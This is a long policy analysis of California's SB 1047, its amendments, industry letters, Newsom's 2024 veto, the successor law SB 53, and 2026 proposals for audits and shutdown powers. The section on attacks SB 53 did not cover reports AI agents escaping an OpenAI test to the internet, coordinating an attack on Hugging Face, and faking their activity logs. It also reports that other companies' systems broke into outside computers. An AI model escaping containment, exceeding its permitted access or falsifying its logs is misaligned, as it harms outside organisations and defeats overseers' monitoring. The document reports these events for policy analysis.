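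A careful developer could expect to win the final case under the enrolled bill. So could a developer whose model had given the terrorist only publicly accessible information, but the August amendments narrowed this exception to information accessible "by an ordinary person". Calvin explained that the exception would therefore not cover a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon.

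The bill's supporters lost the most in enforcement before an attack. Under the July version, the prospect of a fine gave companies a reason to fix careless tests before anyone was hurt. Injunctions only partly replaced this. Calvin noted that California courts grant them only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, and the attorney general would first have to find out that the tests were bad, which the compulsory audits would have made easier.

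### Complaints that the bill had become too weak

*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), published in TechCrunch, reported that the August amendments left the state with less power to hold AI companies to account. Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and said he believed they met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

Some supporters had worried about concessions earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the June amendments in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, though he accepted that the one limiting the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control only spelled out what the bill had already meant. Before Wiener announced the August changes, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, called the bill a step in the right direction but not enough to prevent the potential harms.

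The complaint is right about fines and the standard of care, but the same amendments made other parts of the bill stricter. They required developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which would previously have gone only to the Division. They also made audit rules binding, introduced penalties for auditors' misrepresentations, and allowed the attorney general to publish whistleblowers' complaints.

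### Whether Anthropic endorsed the bill

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote. He placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

He thought the bill's greatest benefit was that it would make companies adopt safety protocols and tell the truth about them. Some developers had no protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. He also welcomed the bill's tying of liability to the quality of a company's protocol. He warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time.

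Amodei's remaining worries were mostly about enforcement before any harm occurred. The bill required auditors to check compliance with all its provisions, including the duty of reasonable care, under rules written by the Government Operations Agency. He feared the agency could use those rules to dictate precautions indirectly, although his best understanding was that this would not happen. He called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". He still objected to the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the breadth of the whistleblower protections and the checks on cloud customers. He expected all these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously.

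Anthropic stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, although it is often said to have endorsed it. Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He offered the pros and cons to "inform your decision" and discussed what California should do whether or not the bill became law. Anthropic had promised its support only if legislators made all the changes it proposed, and they had not. When the Assembly passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which quoted Hinton and the sponsors but did not mention Anthropic. A year later, the company endorsed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53.

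The letter still helped the bill because a company it would regulate had told the governor that compliance was feasible and probably worth the cost. That made it harder for other developers to call the bill unworkable. The Legislature amended the text again on 22 August, so the version that reached Newsom differed from the one Amodei had commented on.

### Meta, Google and the open-source objections

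The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer. Sherman argued that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the bill's safety tests, so developers would have to meet standards that didn't exist. He also said that the bill put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. Meta had a lot at stake because people had downloaded its open Llama models more than 300 million times.

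Meta and Anthropic agreed that safety testing was immature, but Anthropic thought companies should still write down their best attempt and improve it as they learned. The enrolled bill was closer to Anthropic's view than the version Sherman criticised was, because a court would consider whether a developer had been reasonable by the standards of the time.

Other open-source groups wanted responsibility divided differently. A letter published by Mozilla (2024) on 8 August accepted that safety was a shared responsibility but said that the law must allocate it proportionately. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted the AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open AI, as claiming that the bill seemed "intended to freeze open source AI development at the 2024 level". That claim rested largely on the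 shutdown rule, although the June amendments had already dealt with downloaded copies.

The August amendments did more for people who build on open models than for companies like Meta that release them. A company still could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would enable a catastrophe, and its protocol had to address what others might do to the model after release. The drafting also left some doubt about which altered copies the bill covered. Read literally, the enrolled bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This may have excluded the cheap modifications that had worried open-source developers.

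Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. A ranking he had helped devise already placed three Chinese models in the top six, so American developers faced that competition with or without the bill.

Startups mostly feared indirect harm. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors. The coalition that wrote through the R Street Institute had a more specific objection to the cost threshold, which the amendments did not resolve. Because computing gets cheaper, a company that trained a model for just over $100 million could face regulation while a competitor that trained an equally powerful model for less six months later faced none.

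Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. Google and Meta both wrote before the August amendments, so their letters don't show their views on the final text. Business groups that wrote afterwards still opposed the bill. In a letter of 23 August, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), a coalition acknowledged the changes on perjury and on the timing of training, but said that most of the core problems remained, above all liability.

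NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) pointed out that nobody had yet misused a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on, to cause mass casualties. Anthropic had said that most existing systems could not yet cause such a disaster, but it supported rules because it expected that to change. The letter also objected that the Government Operations Agency could redefine which models the law covered. But the agency had no power over the $100 million floor, so it could not have extended the law to cheaper models.

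### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, praised the bill's focus on safe development, but OpenAI (2024) opposed it because frontier AI affected national security and American competitiveness. Kwon preferred one federal framework to a patchwork of state laws, though he thought states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

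PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models but objected to state officials being in charge of them, not to what they would do. Wiener repeated that he would rather Congress acted but doubted that it would, and argued that testing models for catastrophic risks would strengthen national security. Fortune (2024) reported that he dismissed the warning about companies leaving as a "tired argument", since moving away would not have exempted them.

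OpenAI was right that the federal government knows more about weapons. The enrolled bill drew on some of that knowledge by requiring California's guidance to be consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as Amodei had recommended. Kwon's preference for Congress was less convincing, because he didn't name any pending federal bill that would do the same job. The three bills he listed as having OpenAI's support would, as he described them, back the new federal institute, widen access to AI research resources and strengthen the AI workforce. None would have required a company to test a model before releasing it.

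## The votes, the veto and the return of the bill's measures

### The roll calls

SB 1047 won every vote in the Legislature, but opposition grew as it advanced. The Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May 2024, and the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks bills. Nobody voted against the bill in its first four committees, but one member did in the Assembly Judiciary Committee in July and three did in Appropriations in August. By then, technology companies were campaigning hard against it.

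The 48 yes votes in the Assembly came from 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. Democrats held 62 of the 80 seats, so about a quarter of the Democrats didn't vote for the bill. Fifteen members didn't vote. Some may have been absent, but members can also abstain to oppose a colleague's bill quietly, because a bill needs 41 yes votes no matter how many members vote.

A yes vote shows that a legislator was willing to let the text become law, but not that they expected an AI catastrophe. They could have voted yes because of the whistleblower protections or out of loyalty to Wiener. The August votes are much better evidence of support for the final bill than the Senate's vote in May, when the bill still included the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The bill fell six votes short of that in the Assembly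 in August, and the Legislature did not override Newsom's veto.

### Opposition from Congress

Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom in August 2024 to oppose the bill. The signers included Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who both represented parts of Silicon Valley. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that they had called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and described the letter as an unusual intervention in state business. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" on 16 August 2024. She represented San Francisco in Congress, as Wiener did in the state Senate.

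These objections probably mattered more to Newsom than the technology companies' objections, because they came from senior members of his own party. "Hypothetical" was also a fair description in 2024, since no model had yet caused a catastrophe.

Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local in 2026 that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal rules and wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Most of the other signers declined to comment or didn't reply. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

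### Newsom's veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risk. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. The California Chamber of Commerce had made the same point to the Senate in April.

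Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system handled sensitive data or critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He worried about its effect on innovation in California, which was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments, agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and accepting that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", but said the rules must rest on evidence about where AI was heading. He didn't mention open-source software, audits or liability, the subjects of most of the criticism that summer.

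Newsom's point about small models is a reason to regulate more models, and he could have signed the bill and asked for another one to cover them. His point about use resembles Andrew Ng's case for regulating applications and is just as weak on biological weapons. The bill also put its duties on developers, so a business using a large model for some basic function would have had none. Zvi Mowshowitz, annotating the veto message in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

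Wiener responded that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. The three sponsors said in a joint statement that they were disappointed.

On the day of the veto, Newsom also recruited three academics to help develop guardrails for AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, who had written against SB 1047 in Fortune; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, who has since joined Anthropic.

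### Whether size was a poor measure of danger

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures directly relevant to Newsom's objection. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. SB 1047's original threshold would not have covered any of the models trained below that level. Vladimir Nesov noted in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that it may still have covered Anthropic's largest models.

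So Newsom was right that computing power is an unreliable measure of danger. But the models below the threshold were general-purpose ones from a leading company that had learned to get more out of the same computing power, rather than the small, specialised models he had in mind. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June, although it expected this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

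The veto message did not mention that the Government Operations Agency could have reset the bill's computing threshold starting in 2027. According to the text on LegiPlex, the agency could have lowered it to 10^25 if the Board of Frontier Models approved.

However, only the Legislature could have changed the fixed $100 million cost threshold. If 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, as the bill's pairing of the two figures suggests, a model trained with a tenth as many would cost about $10 million and remain exempt.

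Newsom's objection applies equally to SB 53, the successor he signed in 2025, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to that threshold each year, but only the Legislature can enact them.

### SB 53 and the backers who returned

Newsom's experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They proposed a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and outsiders would check those disclosures. They warned against relying on any single threshold and advised against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek could build influential and potentially risky models.

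Wiener based SB 53 on the experts' recommendations. The Assembly passed it 57–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Governor of California's announcement (2025) said it built on the experts' report.

The new law requires much less of developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach". A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for how good the framework must be. Wiener left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its checks on cloud customers and its Board of Frontier Models. He kept CalCompute, again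 as a plan that needed funding.

The Legislature dropped other measures during negotiations over SB 53. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. The Legislature removed that requirement and whistleblower protections for contractors to satisfy opponents, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one way, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to publish its framework or breaking the rules it set for itself, even if nobody has been hurt. SB 1047 reserved its large fines for harm or imminent danger. In July 2024, Anthropic had suggested penalties like SB 53's and asked for the 15-day deadline for incident reports that SB 53 also adopted.

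Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. SB 1047's other sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, did not sponsor SB 53 and was not on the committee's list of supporters. The committee gave no reason. Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for the Action Fund in 2024, was Encode's general counsel by 2026. The listed supporters included the Future of Life Institute, the University of California and two of the labour groups that had backed SB 1047 by the time of the veto, the Service Employees International Union and the California Federation of Labor Unions.

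This time Anthropic fully endorsed the bill, SB 53. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it welcomed the move away from the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said leading companies already did most of what SB 53 required, and the law would keep them from stopping under competitive pressure. Anthropic therefore gave up fairly little by supporting the bill.

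The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups would have dropped their opposition if the bill were changed. They again argued that small developers could build dangerous models, and this time they could quote Newsom's own experts.

### The attacks SB 53 did not cover

SB 53's first big test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI and reached the internet. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had also broken into outside organisations' computers.

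Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This came closest, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the state evidently didn't think it applied. The Legislature had narrowed the list in September 2025 by limiting some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm.

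McCandlish instead blamed the gap on the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold. Both explanations could be true. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* noted that the public learned about the attacks only from independent research and from disclosures by companies and government evaluators. OpenAI let outside investigators examine what its agents had done, but only over an 18-day period. The investigators agreed not to look into how well the company had responded, even though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

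Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The enrolled bill partly supports his claim. It would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Such incidents included a covered model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But OpenAI's models would have had to exceed both thresholds, and the company could have disputed that the attack raised the risk of critical harm.

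It is harder to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Calvin argued that its audits and other duties would have let the state start working on loss-of-control incidents earlier. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. An annual audit might have found weak monitoring, but it could easily have come too late. Being able to shut down the model wouldn't have helped much unless someone at OpenAI had decided to do it.

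### Newsom's turn

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluations, a "kill switch" and reports of a wider range of incidents. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a story from CalMatters, called the order a "change of tune" in response to growing public alarm and noted that Newsom had vetoed some of the same measures two years earlier. He had recently signed two laws setting standards for AI auditors, but neither required companies to hire them.

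The agencies worked with four outside experts and published an 85-page report on 18 November. Its recommendations go well beyond SB 53, and in several areas beyond SB 1047. The comparison below is based on the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

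| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | State report, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment, by auditors the state licenses |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
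| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement | Developers must show they can do it, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Safety standards | Developers write their own protocols and must take reasonable care | Developers write their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards |
| Whistleblowers | Staff, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Adds contractors and former employees |
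| AI that designs AI | No specific limit | No specific limit | The state can cap it |

The biggest difference is over who can order a model shut down. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have needed a court order to force a developer to shut one down, whereas the 2026 proposal would let state officials order an immediate shutdown themselves if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

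The audit proposal also addresses a weakness in SB 1047, which would have let each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Rif Saurous of the AI testing nonprofit METR told a Senate hearing in October that auditors felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report suggests the state consider assigning auditors instead.

Newsom blamed Washington for making stronger state rules necessary. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, had earlier answered criticism of the veto by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also treated SB 53 as a first step that would generate evidence for later laws. This is a reasonable defence of SB 53, and Newsom had said in 2024 that he wanted safety protocols and guardrails. But it doesn't explain why he rejected compulsory audits and a shutdown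 capability that year, and his veto message discussed neither.

Wiener was less forgiving, recalling that critics had called him a "doomer" and dismissed the risks as science fiction. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. He had a political interest in saying so, because he was running for Pelosi's seat in Congress with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote that state's first AI safety bill, also called the veto a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wanted the state to strengthen SB 53.

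The recommendations are not yet law. On 1 December Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on them, and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing before the bills passed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He had not issued the order by 5 December. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call a special session to pass the bills quickly. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on audits, incident reporting and shutdown powers.
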